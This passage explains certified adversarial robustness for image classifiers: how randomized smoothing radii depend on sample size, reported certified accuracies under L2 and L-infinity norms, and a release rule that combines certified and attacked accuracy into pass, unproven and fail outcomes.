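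The system has to estimate p_A by sampling, and a larger sample can support a larger radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises to about 1.9. The amount of computation needed is therefore a serious drawback. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed system, so it doesn't apply if a company releases the plain network instead because it is faster.

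Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a ready-made image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and reached 71%. Guarantees under the L-infinity norm are much weaker. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports 40.06% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best model on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack. Later methods may have improved on these certified results, but the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under existing attacks is still large.

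The norm matters as much for certificates as for attacks. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change to every pixel value at once only if each value changes by at most about 0.33/255. Covering the marketplace's budget of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1. The 71% certificate is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model meets the marketplace's requirement.

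When a certificate uses the right norm and budget, a release rule can combine it with the attack score. If a smoothed model has 45% certified accuracy and 62% accuracy under attack on the same large test set, its true robust accuracy on those images is between 45% and 62%.

| Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|
| 40% | Pass, and no new attack within the budget can reverse it |
| 55% | Unproven. The model passes only until someone finds a better attack |
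| 65% | Fail, because the attacks have already brought it below the threshold |

Most releases today would fall in the middle row. The owner can still approve such a release, but the approval should have an expiry date. A certified pass needs a new test only when the system or its inputs change.
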